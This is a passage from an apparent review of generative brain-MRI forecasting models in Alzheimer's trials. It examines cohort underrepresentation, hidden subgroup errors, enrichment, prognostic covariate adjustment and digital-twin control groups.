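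ADNI is typical of its field. *Quantification of race/ethnicity representation in Alzheimer's disease neuroimaging research in the USA* (Lim, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 2,464 American studies. In the 719 that reported race or ethnicity directly, the median share of participants was 88.9% for white, 7.3% for Black, 3.4% for Hispanic and zero for Asian Americans. The other 1,745 studies did not report race but used data from larger cohorts that did, and 94% of them drew on ten cohorts or databases. If one of those ten has few participants from some group, the same gap appears in hundreds of papers.

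Drug trials have participants similar to those in the training cohorts. *Racial and Ethnic Reporting and Representation in US Alzheimer Clinical Trials* (2026) found a median of 91.3% white participants in trials that reported race, and *UK Dementia Trials Network* (2026) reports that fewer than 12% of trials are in low- and middle-income countries. A generator trained on ADNI may therefore work fairly well for today's trials but become less accurate as trials recruit more widely.

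### ADNI4's recruitment

ADNI4 enrolled its first participant in July 2023. Its recruitment team aimed to recruit at least half of new participants from underrepresented groups, which it defines as racial and ethnic minorities, people with 12 or fewer years of education, and people in rural areas. ADNI's own description of the phase put the goal at 50 to 60%, but the version online in August 2026 no longer gave a goal. By April 2024, 21 of the first 35 new participants were from these groups, though none were from rural areas.

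The racial and ethnic mix of participants has changed substantially in the latest figures (last row of the table). Education has changed much less, and the average is only about half a year lower than in ADNI3. ADNI has started a sub-study to address this, which will enrol up to 200 patients of community health centres, including people with little or no medical insurance.

These participants will take years to improve long-range forecasts, because a generator learns about change only from people with at least two scans. Nobody who joined in 2023 can have scans ten years apart before 2033. In the ADNI data that Shiferaw and colleagues assembled, 103 people had scans ten years apart, and they must have joined before ADNI3 began in 2016. Only 4.4% of participants in those early phases were Black. If Black participants stayed in the study as often as everyone else, four or five of the 103 were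 Black. Rivera Mindt and colleagues report that underrepresented groups are less likely to take part in follow-up visits, so the true number may be lower.

### What a generator predicts for a rare group

During training, a generator's settings change so as to reduce its average error over all pairs of scans. If 95% of the pairs come from one group, fitting that group well lowers the average far more than fitting anyone else. Suppose that the majority loses brain tissue at a rate $r_{\text{maj}}$, a smaller group with a share $p$ of the pairs loses it at $r_{\text{min}}$, and nothing in the baseline data distinguishes the two. The forecast with the lowest squared error is then the same for everybody:

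$$\hat r = (1-p)\,r_{\text{maj}} + p\,r_{\text{min}}$$

When $p$ is small, this is almost the majority's rate.

If the baseline data do distinguish the groups, the generator can in principle learn a separate rate for each. But a rate learned from a handful of people is mostly noise, so statisticians commonly pull it towards the overall average:

$$\hat r_g = w\,\bar r_g + (1-w)\,\bar r, \qquad w = \frac{n_g}{n_g + k}$$

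Here $\bar r_g$ is the average among the $n_g$ people in the group, $\bar r$ is the average for everyone, and $k$ is the variance between individuals divided by the variance between groups. If the SD is 2 percentage points between individuals and 0.5 between groups, $k$ is 16. The group's own data then get a weight of 0.24 with five people and 0.86 with 100. The usual methods of stopping neural networks from memorising their training data have a similar effect, although the networks do not use this formula.

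Leaving groups out of the training cohorts only causes errors if their brains change at different rates, and the evidence on that is incomplete. Lim and colleagues cite a study in which Mexican Americans had neurodegeneration at younger ages than non-Hispanic white people. They also cite findings that Black patients with raised amyloid (a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease) have smaller hippocampi and thinner cortex than comparable white patients. Other studies found no such differences, and a smaller hippocampus at one visit does not show how fast it is shrinking.

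Race may also stand in for other things that affect the brain. *Contributions of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative to advancing AD research* (Veitch, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes research that linked more education to a median 1.9-year delay in the onset of atrophy. Other studies in the review link disadvantaged neighbourhoods to differences in the cortex, though Veitch and colleagues say it remains unclear whether social conditions cause these effects directly. A generator that works equally well for Black and white graduates could still fail for people of any race who left school at 14.

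### A pooled error that hides a subgroup

Suppose that 95% of a cohort loses 4% of hippocampal volume over two years and a subgroup of 5% loses 6%. The generator can't distinguish them, so it predicts the overall average of 4.1% for everyone. Within each group, individual losses follow a bell curve with an SD of 2 points. Testing the generator on new people with the same mix gives these results:

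| | Real average loss | Predicted loss | Average signed error (points) | Average absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (95%) | 4.0% | 4.1% | +0.1 | 1.60 |
| Subgroup (5%) | 6.0% | 4.1% | −1.9 | 2.27 |
| Everyone | 4.1% | 4.1% | 0 | 1.63 |

The pooled signed error is exactly zero, although the generator misses almost a third of the loss in the subgroup. Including the subgroup raises the absolute error, which is closer to what developers usually publish, from 1.60 to only 1.63. A reader would not suspect a problem from either pooled figure.

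Suppose a trial uses this generator for its whole control group and tests a drug that does nothing. If 5% of the participants belong to the subgroup, the overall result is correct on average, but a separate analysis of the subgroup would show the drug appearing to cause an extra 1.9 points of brain loss. If the subgroup instead declined more slowly than the majority, the drug would appear to protect it.

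The overall result is also biased if the trial recruits a different mix of participants. With 35% of participants from the subgroup, untreated people would lose an average of 4.7%, but the generator would still predict 4.1%. The drug would appear to cause 0.6 percentage points of extra loss across the whole trial. A sponsor would create this bias by recruiting a more representative set of patients while keeping an old generator.

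### What developers have tested

The main evaluations in the papers on BrLP, AG-LDM, ProgFormer, InBrainSyn, CLIMB and MRExtrap do not report errors by race or ethnicity, and neither do those by Farki and colleagues or Shiferaw and colleagues. Some report errors by diagnosis, which shows that developers can do this kind of analysis when they have the labels. Shiferaw and colleagues' test on AIBL comes closest to a comparison between countries, but AIBL's participants were much healthier than ADNI's, so the result does not isolate the effect of country.

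Direct evidence about unequal performance therefore comes from related kinds of model. The most relevant evidence concerns segmentation programs, because developers judge a generator by the volumes these programs measure. In *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025), Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues tested four programs on the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain involved in reward. An expert had outlined it by hand on scans of Americans aged 22 to 35. Danaee and colleagues made four versions of each program, each using scans from only one group (Black women, Black men, white women or white men), and tested every version on 78 other people from all four groups.

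Two of the four programs drew more accurate outlines when the training and test subjects were of the same race. The Dice score rose by about 0.02 for ANTs, an older method that fits hand-labelled example scans to each new one, and by about 0.01 for the neural network UNesT. Another network, nnU-Net, did about equally well whether or not the races matched. Matching by sex alone made no significant difference to any of the four programs.

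The effect on volume was more serious. In the hand-drawn outlines, the size of the structure differed between Black and white participants, but this difference was not detectable in the automatic programs' volumes, except on one side of the brain in one version. Some versions were also inaccurate for all participants. ANTs with Black men's scans as its examples gave average volumes 27 to 28% below the expert's, while nnU-Net trained on white men's scans came within 2%.

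Training on a single group is an extreme case, and the participants were young adults without dementia, so the sizes of these errors do not carry over to the hippocampus in old age. But the study shows a weakness in how developers test generators, because the same program usually measures both the real and the generated scan. If the program underestimates a structure's volume by 20% in one group on both scans, the volumes agree and the generator appears accurate. If the program removes a real difference between groups, the test cannot show whether the generator removed it too. Checking the program's measurements against hand-drawn outlines on a sample of scans from each group would show whether this is happening.

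In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on skin photographs, chest X-rays and brain MRI. They scored image quality separately for each group with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistical features of generated and real images. For skin photographs, the variance of this score across skin tones was 862 with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and 317 with FairGen, which the team designed to treat groups more evenly. For brain MRI, the variance fell from 16.5 to 2.0.

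The brain result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups were people under 75 and people 75 or over. Li and colleagues did not compare races on MRI, and they say that few public MRI datasets have both disease labels and the necessary demographic information. They also generated single slices, using 1,234 images from 150 people in OASIS, and did not forecast follow-up scans. Experts choosing between a real and a generated MRI slice picked the generated one as better showing the features of the disease only 25% of the time.

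Their study gives reason for caution about training models on generated scans. The baseline dementia classifier scored 48.2 on a combined measure of how accurately and evenly it performed across the two age groups. It scored 34.2 with images from Stable Diffusion and 52.4 with images from FairGen. Generated images can therefore make another model less fair or more fair, depending on how the generator was built.

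### How much a finding of no difference is worth

In *Translating MRI to PET through Conditional Diffusion Models with Enhanced Pathology Awareness*, Li, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) tested their model PASTA, which turns an MRI scan into a positron emission tomography (PET) scan from about the same time, showing how much glucose each part of the brain uses. They compared its errors by age, sex and diagnosis in 123 people from ADNI and found no significant differences after correcting for multiple testing. They concluded that PASTA performs equitably across these groups, but they did not test race.

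The paper does not give the size of each group, but its balanced data split allows an estimate. About 25 of the 123 people would have had Alzheimer's disease and about 37 would have been cognitively normal. The average error was 0.0357 in the patients, about 10% higher than the 0.0326 in the healthy people. With groups of that size, a simple test gives a $p$-value of about 0.01. Multiplying by ten to correct for the ten possible comparisons within the three categories raises it to about 0.1, which is not significant. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 17% more error in the patients. These data fit a modest real difference better than no difference.

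The test was weaker still for the youngest participants. If the 123 people had the same ages as ADNI as a whole, about five were under 60. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a higher error in that group only if the error was about 25% above that of people in their seventies. The error measure also averages over the whole image, which can hide a mistake in a small region. PASTA may well perform evenly across groups, but 123 people are too few to establish that for small groups.

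### Testing on another cohort from the same country

Developers often present results from a second cohort as evidence that a generator works for new people. BrLP's developers, for example, used NACC, which collects data from Alzheimer's research centres across the United States. Such a test can reveal that a generator depends on quirks of ADNI's scans, but it is much less likely to reveal errors for people missing from both cohorts.

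*Comparable performance of the NACC Uniform Data Set version 3* describes NACC's participants as disproportionately white and highly educated. They were referred or volunteered, and are not representative of Americans with or without dementia. The St Louis centre that produced OASIS-3, part of BrLP's training data, also contributes to NACC. If a subgroup with a large error makes up 5% of each cohort, the average error will be almost the same in both and look reassuring, as in the table above.

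Developers could learn more from NACC by reporting results for each centre separately. *NACC data* covers 51,984 people recruited at 42 centres between 2005 and 2024, and the share who joined before age 70 ranges from 19% at one centre to 78% at another. An average over all centres hides how well a generator works at the centres with the fewest or most people under 70.

Some American cohorts would provide a harder test. *Temporalis muscle biomarkers from routine brain MRI and risk of dementia* compared 750 people from ADNI with 532 from the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities study (ARIC). In the ARIC sample, 24% of participants were Black, compared with 7% in the ADNI sample. The ARIC participants were also older and heavier, had lower scores on a cognitive test and were less likely to carry the main risk gene for Alzheimer's disease. *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for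 neuroimaging dementia pattern classification* (2026) used a research centre in South Texas as one of two external tests for its dementia classifiers. Developers of follow-up generators could also test their models on such cohorts, wherever repeat scans exist.

### Scanners and coexisting disease

ADNI standardised its imaging methods so that scans from different sites would be comparable. Ordinary hospitals have scanners of different makes, ages and field strengths, and they choose settings to suit the patient and the time available. A generator trained on research scans may give its output the contrast of a research scan even when the patient's baseline scan has a different contrast. The effect would be the same as changing scanners partway through a study.

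Scanner effects can also be mistaken for effects of race. If most patients from a minority group attend a hospital with an older scanner, errors caused by the scanner will concentrate in that group. Models can pick up such incidental features. Danaee and colleagues cite a study of heart MRI in which racial bias came from parts of the image outside the heart, and cropping the images narrowed the gap between Black and white patients. To separate the two causes, developers need scans of people from each group on each type of scanner.

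Coexisting disease is a problem even within ADNI. Veitch and colleagues report that only about a third of its participants followed the course expected from Alzheimer's disease alone. The rest had milder or more severe symptoms than the state of their brain predicted, for reasons including resilience, damaged blood vessels and Lewy body disease, in which another protein builds up in the brain. Aisen and colleagues recall that when ADNI began using PET scans for amyloid, about 25% of participants with mild dementia and 45% of those with mild cognitive impairment did not have raised amyloid levels.

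A generator given only the label "mild cognitive impairment" therefore learns an average over several diseases, weighted by their proportions in ADNI. A clinic whose patients have more vascular disease will get forecasts based on the wrong mixture. ADNI also excludes some conditions, such as multiple sclerosis, so its data contain no confirmed cases of them, and a generator trained on ADNI alone has no basis for predicting their course.

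### What rebalancing and local training can repair

The simplest remedy is rebalancing, which gives a rare group more weight during training, for instance by showing its scans to the model more often. This helps when the group has enough people and the baseline data distinguish them from everyone else. If the baseline data do not distinguish them, rebalancing reduces the group's error but increases everyone else's. In the example above, weighting the two groups equally would make the generator predict a 5% loss for everyone. The subgroup's error would shrink from −1.9 to −1.0, but the majority's would grow from +0.1 to +1.0. If 5% of a trial's participants came from the subgroup and all its controls were generated, a drug with no effect would then appear to prevent 0.9 points of brain loss.

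Repeating a small group's scans in training does not make the estimate of its average loss more precise. With five people and an SD of 2 points, the standard error of the average is 0.9 points, even if the model processes each pair of scans 20 times. Generating extra scans has the same limit if the generator learned from those five people. FairGen combines rebalancing with the judgement of physicians, who chose the images that best showed signs of dementia in each age group. Their choices add some outside knowledge of how a diseased brain looks, but no measurements of how fast it changes.

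Collecting more varied real data is more promising. In the segmentation study, the version of UNesT with the highest and most even accuracy across the four groups was trained on 120 scans, 30 from each group. The single-group versions were trained on only 30 to 33 scans each, so part of the improvement may have come from the larger number of scans.

Developers could also give the generator a person's race as an input. Two patients with identical scans and histories would then get different forecasts because of their race, even if schooling or vascular disease caused the average difference between racial groups. Measuring those causes directly would be better, and ADNI4 has begun to record quality of education, neighbourhood disadvantage, discrimination and stress.

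Local fine-tuning means training an existing generator a little further on scans from the place where it will be used. One scan per patient is enough to adapt it to the look of a local scanner's images, but correcting the rate of atrophy it predicts takes real scans of the same local patients at two times. If prediction errors have an SD of 2 points, estimating the average error to within half a point takes real follow-up scans from about 62 people in each group the clinic wants to check. The clinic could also use those scans to correct the group's average by prediction-powered inference, without retraining the generator. Fine-tuning on so few people may make the generator worse for others, so the clinic would have to test it again on all patient groups.

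None of these methods works for a group in which nobody has a second scan. Klein, Han and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Portable Accessible MRI in Dementia Research* that portable scanners could help, because they can be taken to nursing homes, community centres and remote areas. Most portable scanners have much weaker magnets than standard ones, and Klein and colleagues say that researchers still have to work out how the portable images relate to decades of standard scans. A generator trained on ADNI would need retraining before it could start from a portable image, but atrophy measured on two real portable scans would not depend on ADNI's participants.

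## Evidence from re-analysed and simulated trials

Testing a prediction model in a new Alzheimer's trial takes years, so researchers usually test it on data they already have. Some re-analyse a finished trial with the model's predictions added. Others simulate a trial by drawing participants from a cohort such as ADNI, assigning them at random to two groups, and reducing the decline in one group by an assumed drug effect. Most of these studies concern enrichment or prognostic covariates, which keep every participant's real outcome, and a few concern replacing the control group. The BrLP study tested generated scans, but nearly all the others tested predicted scores on clinical scales.

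### Selecting people who will decline quickly

If a drug slows brain loss, its effect is easier to detect in people who would otherwise lose a lot. In the earlier examples, patients lost an average of 4% of hippocampal volume over two years, with an SD of 2 percentage points. If a drug prevents a quarter of that loss, a trial needs about 84 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting the effect. If researchers instead admit only the half of candidates with the highest predicted loss, and the predictions correlate with real losses at 0.5, the average loss among those admitted rises to 4.8% and about 49 people per group are enough. The researchers have to assess about 98 candidates per group, but they follow about 35 fewer people per group for two years.

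Puglisi and colleagues tested whether BrLP could make this kind of selection. They used everyone in their test data who had a real scan two years after the first, 154 people in the internal set and 165 in the external one, and ranked them by how much hippocampal volume they had actually lost. BrLP then generated a two-year scan for each person from the baseline scan. The researchers picked the 50 people with the largest predicted loss and counted how many were among the 50 with the largest actual loss. They repeated this for groups of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. For comparison, they also selected people at random and with a plain regression that predicts the later volume from baseline data without producing an image. The table shows how many more fast progressors each method found than random selection did, averaged over the six group sizes.

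| Selection method | Internal set | External set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrLP | 20.45% | 15.28% | 5.17 |
| Regression without images | 25.65% | 18.83% | 6.82 |

Random choice does fairly well in this test because the groups are large. Picking 75 of the 154 people at random would identify about 49% of the real top 75. If the percentages in the table are relative increases, as the wording suggests, BrLP identifies about 59% and the regression about 61%. In the largest group, 100 of 154, the "fast progressors" include everyone except roughly the slowest third.

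The regression appears to be the same auxiliary model that supplies BrLP with its predicted volumes. If so, BrLP generated a scan from the regression's prediction, and measurements from that scan were slightly less accurate than the prediction itself. Generating the scan took extra computing time without making the choice of participants more accurate.

Puglisi and colleagues argue that BrLP may generalise better to new populations because its advantage shrank less on the external data. But proportionally, both methods lost about a quarter of their advantage (25% for BrLP and 27% for the regression), and the regression was still ahead on the external set. With about 160 people in each test, differences this small could easily be due to chance. They also didn't simulate a drug, so their test shows how well BrLP ranks people but not how much it would improve a trial.

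In *AI‐driven patient selection can drastically reduce sample sizes*, Tam, Laurent and colleagues (2025) simulated Alzheimer's trials. All four work for Perceiv AI, which developed the selection model, AD-Px Core. They applied the entry criteria of recent Alzheimer's trials to pooled data from more than 5,300 patients. In half of the simulations they randomised everyone eligible, and in the others they first removed patients who the model predicted would not decline. The outcome was the change over 18 months on the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB), a clinician's rating of memory, judgement and daily functioning in which higher scores mean worse dementia.

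To detect a drug that slows decline by 30% with 90% power, the selective trial needed 22% fewer participants than the ordinary trial, screened about as many candidates, and cost $91 million less. Tam's group does not report whether the model was trained on data from any of the patients in the simulations. If it was, its selections would look better than they would with new patients. The 30% effect is also an assumption, so the simulation cannot show whether the people the model selects would respond to a real drug.

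### The re-analysis of AMARANTH

A re-analysis of the AMARANTH trial suggests that trials may be wrong to select the people who decline fastest. AMARANTH tested lanabecestat, which blocks an enzyme the body needs to make amyloid, in patients with mild cognitive impairment due to Alzheimer's disease or with mild dementia. According to *Turning failure into success*, it enrolled about 2,200 people. The drug lowered amyloid, but the sponsors stopped the trial early because an interim analysis showed that a cognitive benefit was unlikely.

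Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency*, re-analysed data from 1,354 of these patients. Several of the researchers work for AstraZeneca, which helped to develop lanabecestat. Their model, trained on data from 256 people in ADNI, generates no images. It combines three baseline measurements into one score: amyloid level from PET, grey matter density in the medial temporal lobe from MRI, and whether the person carries the risk gene APOE4. The researchers used the score to label patients as slow or rapid progressors and compared drug and placebo within each group. The table gives the average worsening on the CDR-SB over two years, adjusted for differences such as age.

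| Predicted course | Placebo (points) | Lanabecestat 50 mg (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.21 | 1.03 |
| Rapid | 2.74 | 2.86 |

Vaghari and colleagues report 46% slowing in slow progressors, although the averages in the table give 53%. A simple comparison of the changes in this group gave $p = 0.016$, and a test of whether the drug's effect over time depended on the predicted course was also significant ($p < 0.05$). The drug made no significant difference to rapid progressors ($p = 0.80$), and a 20 mg dose made no significant difference to either group.

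Several results cast doubt on whether lanabecestat helped the slow progressors. On the trial's primary outcome, the ADAS-Cog13, which tests memory, language and other abilities, the slow group declined 39% less with the drug, but this was far from significant ($p = 0.37$). Two doses, two groups and two scales make eight comparisons, and correcting for them by multiplying the p-value of 0.016 by eight gives about 0.13. The adjusted averages are stronger evidence of a benefit, since they differ by 1.18 points, more than three times the standard error. They come from a statistical model that also uses patients who had no two-year visit. Judging by the published effect size, the simple comparison included only about 90 people, probably because the sponsors ended the trial early.

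The placebo group also shows how well the model predicted decline without the drug. On the CDR-SB, placebo patients predicted to progress slowly worsened nearly as much as those predicted to progress rapidly. The two groups' courses did not differ significantly on this scale ($p = 0.38$), though they did on the ADAS-Cog13. The drug may therefore look effective partly because the slow progressors on placebo did unusually badly.

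Vaghari and colleagues calculate from the effect they observed that a new trial in slow progressors would need 82 people per group, compared with 762 if it admitted everyone. But they observed that effect in about 90 people, so the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval is compatible with anything from about 25 to more than 2,000 people per group. Researchers who plan a trial around a subgroup because it had the best result are also likely to overestimate the effect and recruit too few people.

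### Objections to enrichment

If the AMARANTH result is real, a team that had enriched the trial with rapid progressors would have left out the only patients who benefited. Vaghari and colleagues suggest that the rapid progressors were already too far into the disease for a drug that lowers amyloid. Welchman and Kourtzi, one of whom works at the company Prodromic, add in *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI* (2025) that the right group depends on the drug, and that a treatment aimed at tau may suit rapid progressors better. Even if sponsors could predict decline perfectly, they could not choose whom to enrol from that prediction alone.

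The saving in the hippocampal example also depended on the assumption that the drug prevents a quarter of each person's loss, so people who lose more benefit more. If the drug prevented one percentage point of loss in everyone, the enriched trial would need about 71 people per group, much closer to the 84 needed without enrichment. If the drug didn't work in fast decliners, enrolling more of them would not show a benefit.

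A smaller trial leaves doctors unsure whether the result applies to patients who decline slowly, and it also gives them less information about side effects. If a drug causes a serious reaction in 1 of every 200 people, the chance of at least one case is 98% in a trial that treats 762 people but only 34% in one that treats 82.

Selection errors may also exclude some groups more than others. Suppose two groups of patients both lose 4% of hippocampal volume on average, but the generator predicts an average loss of only 3% for the second because its training cohort included few such people. If predictions have an SD of 1 percentage point and the trial admits anyone with a predicted loss above 4%, half of the first group qualifies but only about 16% of the second. The trial would then under-represent the groups that ADNI under-recruited, even if it invited everyone. Welchman and Kourtzi acknowledge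 this risk and call for checks that selection models do not systematically exclude particular demographic groups.

Supporters of enrichment can reply that none of this makes the trial's comparison unfair. The team selects people before randomisation, using only baseline data, so the model's mistakes affect the drug and placebo groups alike. A poor model wastes money and narrows the group that the result applies to, but if the drug does nothing, the trial still has only a 5% chance of finding a false effect.

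Randomisation made the comparison among AMARANTH's slow progressors fair too, but it doesn't prevent researchers from choosing which comparison to emphasise after seeing the results. Welchman and Kourtzi point out that the model was trained only on ADNI data, without any information about the trial's outcome. They also concede that the analysis was post hoc, and recommend defining the subgroup before the next trial begins. One design they suggest would enrol both slow and rapid progressors, randomise each group separately and stop enrolling a group if an interim analysis suggests that it isn't benefiting. This design would produce evidence about both groups and, when one clearly doesn't respond, could need almost as few participants as enrichment.

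### How prognostic covariate adjustment works

A trial can also use predictions without excluding anybody. *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (Schuler, Walsh and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory of prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA. All five authors worked for Unlearn.AI, a company that makes digital twins for trials. In PROCOVA, the prognostic covariate comes from a model trained on past patients who did not receive the new drug.

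If the prediction has a correlation of $r$ with the outcome, the regression can account for a share $r^2$ of the variation between people. The number of participants a trial needs is proportional to the variation that remains, so

$$n_{\text{adjusted}} \approx (1 - r^2)\, n_{\text{unadjusted}}$$

With a correlation of $r = 0.35$, $r^2$ is 0.12, so the trial needs about 12% fewer people. Halving the number of people would require a correlation of about 0.71.

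A sponsor can also keep the treated group at full size and reduce only the control group. If the two groups would otherwise be equal, the control group shrinks to $(1-r^2)/(1+r^2)$ of its original size. The table shows both versions.

| Correlation of prediction with outcome | Reduction if both groups shrink equally | Reduction in controls if only they shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 8% |
| 0.35 | 12% | 22% |
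| 0.50 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 66% |

The last column contains larger percentages for the same gain in precision. With a correlation of 0.35, for example, 22% fewer controls means only 11% fewer people in the trial.

These savings are relative to an unadjusted analysis, but trials often already adjust for a few baseline measurements. If age and the baseline score account for 8% of the variation, and adding the model's prediction raises this to 12%, the prediction reduces the number of participants needed by only about 4%. *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) recommends including a few baseline covariates alongside the prediction, because a model trained on a different population may not make the best use of the trial's own information.

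Schuler and colleagues prove that no reasonable method of analysis can be more precise than PROCOVA in a large trial if the model is perfect and the drug has the same effect on everyone. They estimate that, in practice, trials could enrol 10% to 30% fewer participants. Adding past patients directly to the control group also increases power, but they note that it cannot strictly control the rate of false findings.

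In a trial that measures brain volume, the team could measure the predicted atrophy on a generated scan and use it as the covariate. However, BrLP's selection test suggests that a regression without images could supply a covariate at least as good.

### Why a poor prediction does so much less harm as a covariate

Suppose that untreated people lose 4% of hippocampal volume and people on a drug lose 3%. A generator predicts a loss of 2.5% for untreated people, which is 1.5 points too low. If the team uses the prediction as a covariate, the error is the same in both groups and changes only the regression's constant term, so the estimated benefit is still 1 point on average. If the team instead uses the generated scans as the control group, it compares a real loss of 3% with a predicted loss of 2.5%, and an effective drug appears to increase hippocampal loss by half a point. BrLP's published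 errors are large enough that a shared error of this size is possible.

*On the uncertainty from the first-stage estimation of prognostic covariate adjustment* (2026) explains that the estimated treatment effect approaches the true effect as the trial grows, even if the prediction model and the regression are both wrong. The quality of the prediction model affects only the precision of the estimate. Even useless predictions, which get almost no weight in the regression, raise the variance of the estimate by only about half a percent in a trial of 200 people.

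*How to improve statistical power in a trial with SCA2 patients*, on an inherited disease that damages the cerebellum, lists several conditions for this protection, including that the prediction must depend only on baseline data and that researchers must train the model independently of the trial. In its usual form, Wan and colleagues' generator would break the first condition because it uses the diagnosis at follow-up. If the drug prevented dementia in some treated people, the generator would predict milder atrophy for them. The regression would then attribute part of the drug's benefit to the prediction, and the drug would look less effective than it was.

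The method does not make a trial's result significant when the drug effect is too small to detect. In the SCA2 trial, prognostic adjustment narrowed the confidence intervals, but the result remained non-significant.

### Savings in AWARE and in simulated trials

The AWARE trial provides a test on real outcomes from 453 people with early Alzheimer's disease, who were randomised to placebo or one of three doses of tilavonemab, an antibody against tau, for 96 weeks. In *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology*, Wang, Florian and colleagues (2025) predicted how each participant would change on two clinical scales if given placebo. The researchers work for AbbVie, which supplied the trial data, and Unlearn.AI, which supplied the method.

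The predictions had correlations of 0.360 on the CDR-SB and 0.305 on a version of the ADAS-Cog with the real changes. Squaring these correlations gives 13% and 9%, which fits the reported fall of about 11% in unexplained variation compared with an unadjusted analysis. Wang and colleagues conclude that a similar trial could enrol 5 to 10% fewer people. They also found that the predictions varied less than the real outcomes, as expected from the theory.

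The company has publicised larger reductions. In an interview with NeurologyLive, a speaker for the platform cited reductions of up to 15% overall and 26% in the control group for a phase 2 study with AbbVie, and up to 33% fewer controls in a retrospective analysis of three phase 3 trials with Johnson & Johnson. These figures are upper limits, and the 33% applies only to controls, so they do not contradict the more modest result from AWARE.

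In *Leveraging digital twins for sample size reduction*, Kusiak, Mak‐McCully and colleagues (2025) simulated TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, the trial in which the anti-amyloid drug donanemab slowed cognitive decline. All four work for Unlearn.AI. Instead of the trial's own participants, they used people from the company's data who met the entry criteria, randomised them into two groups and gave one group simulated improvements based on donanemab's published effects. With digital twins as covariates, the trial could have enrolled up to 24% fewer controls and reached the same conclusion about its primary outcome, a combined scale of cognition and daily functioning.

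By the formula above, 24% fewer controls corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 and to 12% fewer participants overall, so the result is close to AWARE's. The simulation is weaker evidence because its participants came from the company's own data, and Kusiak and colleagues do not report whether the twin generator had been trained on any of them. They add that a sponsor could instead keep the trial at full size and have up to 15% more power for secondary outcomes. This would also help with safety, because doctors could still watch for side effects in the same number of people.

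Two researchers at McGill University designed a method in which the twins are real people. Andrews and Collins (2025), in *A digital twin technique using external observational data to reduce sample sizes*, started with 670 ADNI participants who would have qualified for a trial of another anti-amyloid drug, lecanemab. For every trial participant, on drug or placebo, the method finds the 20 most similar people in this pool, judged by their baseline characteristics. It then expresses the participant's change on the CDR-SB as a distance from the average of those 20, in units of their standard deviation:

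$$z_i = \frac{Y_i - \bar{Y}_{\text{20 twins}}}{\text{SD}_{\text{20 twins}}}$$

The analysis compares the average $z$ in the drug group with the average in the placebo group. Because both groups are real, any difference between ADNI and trial participants affects both. For a simulated drug that slows decline by 25%, the design needed about 1,600 participants to reach 90% power, compared with about 2,100 for a conventional trial.

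The estimated saving of about 24% is probably too high. Andrews and Collins created their trial participants by resampling the same 670 people and adding noise, so a participant's 20 twins could include the person that participant was copied from. Participants in a real trial would have no such match. A later version, *A digital twin methodology using real patient data for sample size reduction*, combines the matching with prediction-powered inference, which uses participants' real outcomes to correct errors in the predictions.

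The smallest saving in these studies, 5 to 10%, is the one based on real trial outcomes. All three studies predict clinical scores. A generator might forecast atrophy better or worse than these models forecast cognition, but nobody has published the correlation between predicted and real atrophy across trial participants, so the saving from generated scans is unknown. Shiferaw and colleagues' correlation of 0.478 measures how well a forecast locates change within the brain, so it cannot substitute for the missing figure.

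### Attempts to replace the control group

*Causal inference and digital twins* argues for replacing part of a control group with simulated outcomes. Some people refuse to join trials because they might receive a placebo, and digital twins have reproduced the results of some past trials from observational data. *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* (2026) develops statistical methods for trials in which everyone receives the drug, with case studies in ALS and Huntington's disease.

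Once the randomised controls have gone, the trial depends on an assumption that randomisation would have made unnecessary. Let $Y^0$ be the outcome a person would have without the drug. For predictions from an outside cohort to give the right answer, people with the same baseline data $X$ must have the same average untreated outcome in the trial and in the cohort:

$$E[Y^0 \mid X, \text{trial}] = E[Y^0 \mid X, \text{cohort}]$$

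The assumption fails if trial participants differ from the cohort in something $X$ omits, such as another illness, the care they receive or how the study measures their outcomes. The trial data cannot show whether the assumption holds, because every participant receives treatment.

A follow-up of TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 shows how hard it can be to replace a control group, even with real people. In the trial's extension, participants who had been on placebo began taking donanemab, which left no placebo group for comparison. *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer’s disease* describes the substitute, a group of ADNI participants weighted to resemble the trial's participants in age, sex, risk gene and scores on three clinical scales. The researchers could not balance baseline amyloid levels because 43% of the selected ADNI participants had no such measurement. Baseline amyloid is one of the characteristics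 that matter most, since donanemab removes amyloid. The analyses were exploratory, and the randomised part of the trial had already tested the drug against placebo.

*Assessment of clinical and neuroimaging efficacy of treatment targeting tau pathology* compares whole-brain volume in people who took HMTM, a drug aimed at tau, with that in placebo groups from other trials. Over 78 weeks, the differences were about 6 to 9 cubic centimetres in the drug's favour, and they were similar whichever placebo group the researchers used. However, all of these placebo groups could bias the result in the same way if their participants or scanning methods differed from those of the HMTM trial. The researchers left ADNI out of this comparison because it had no data at 78 weeks and because its participants had joined an observational study rather than a trial. Most models that generate follow-up scans were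 trained on ADNI, so the concern about observational participants would apply to them too.

The best result for replacing real controls comes from a re-analysis of I-CONECT, a trial that randomised 186 socially isolated people aged 75 or over, with normal cognition or mild cognitive impairment, to frequent video chats or a short weekly phone call. In *Digital twins techniques in the design of Alzheimer’s disease clinical trials*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the real controls with up to 20 similar people from NACC for each treated participant. They also trained a model to predict how treated people would have changed without the chats.

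| Outcome after six months | Effect with real controls | Effect with matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| General cognitive test | 1.67 | 1.46 to 1.97 |
| Naming animals | 2.56 | 2.31 to 3.34 |

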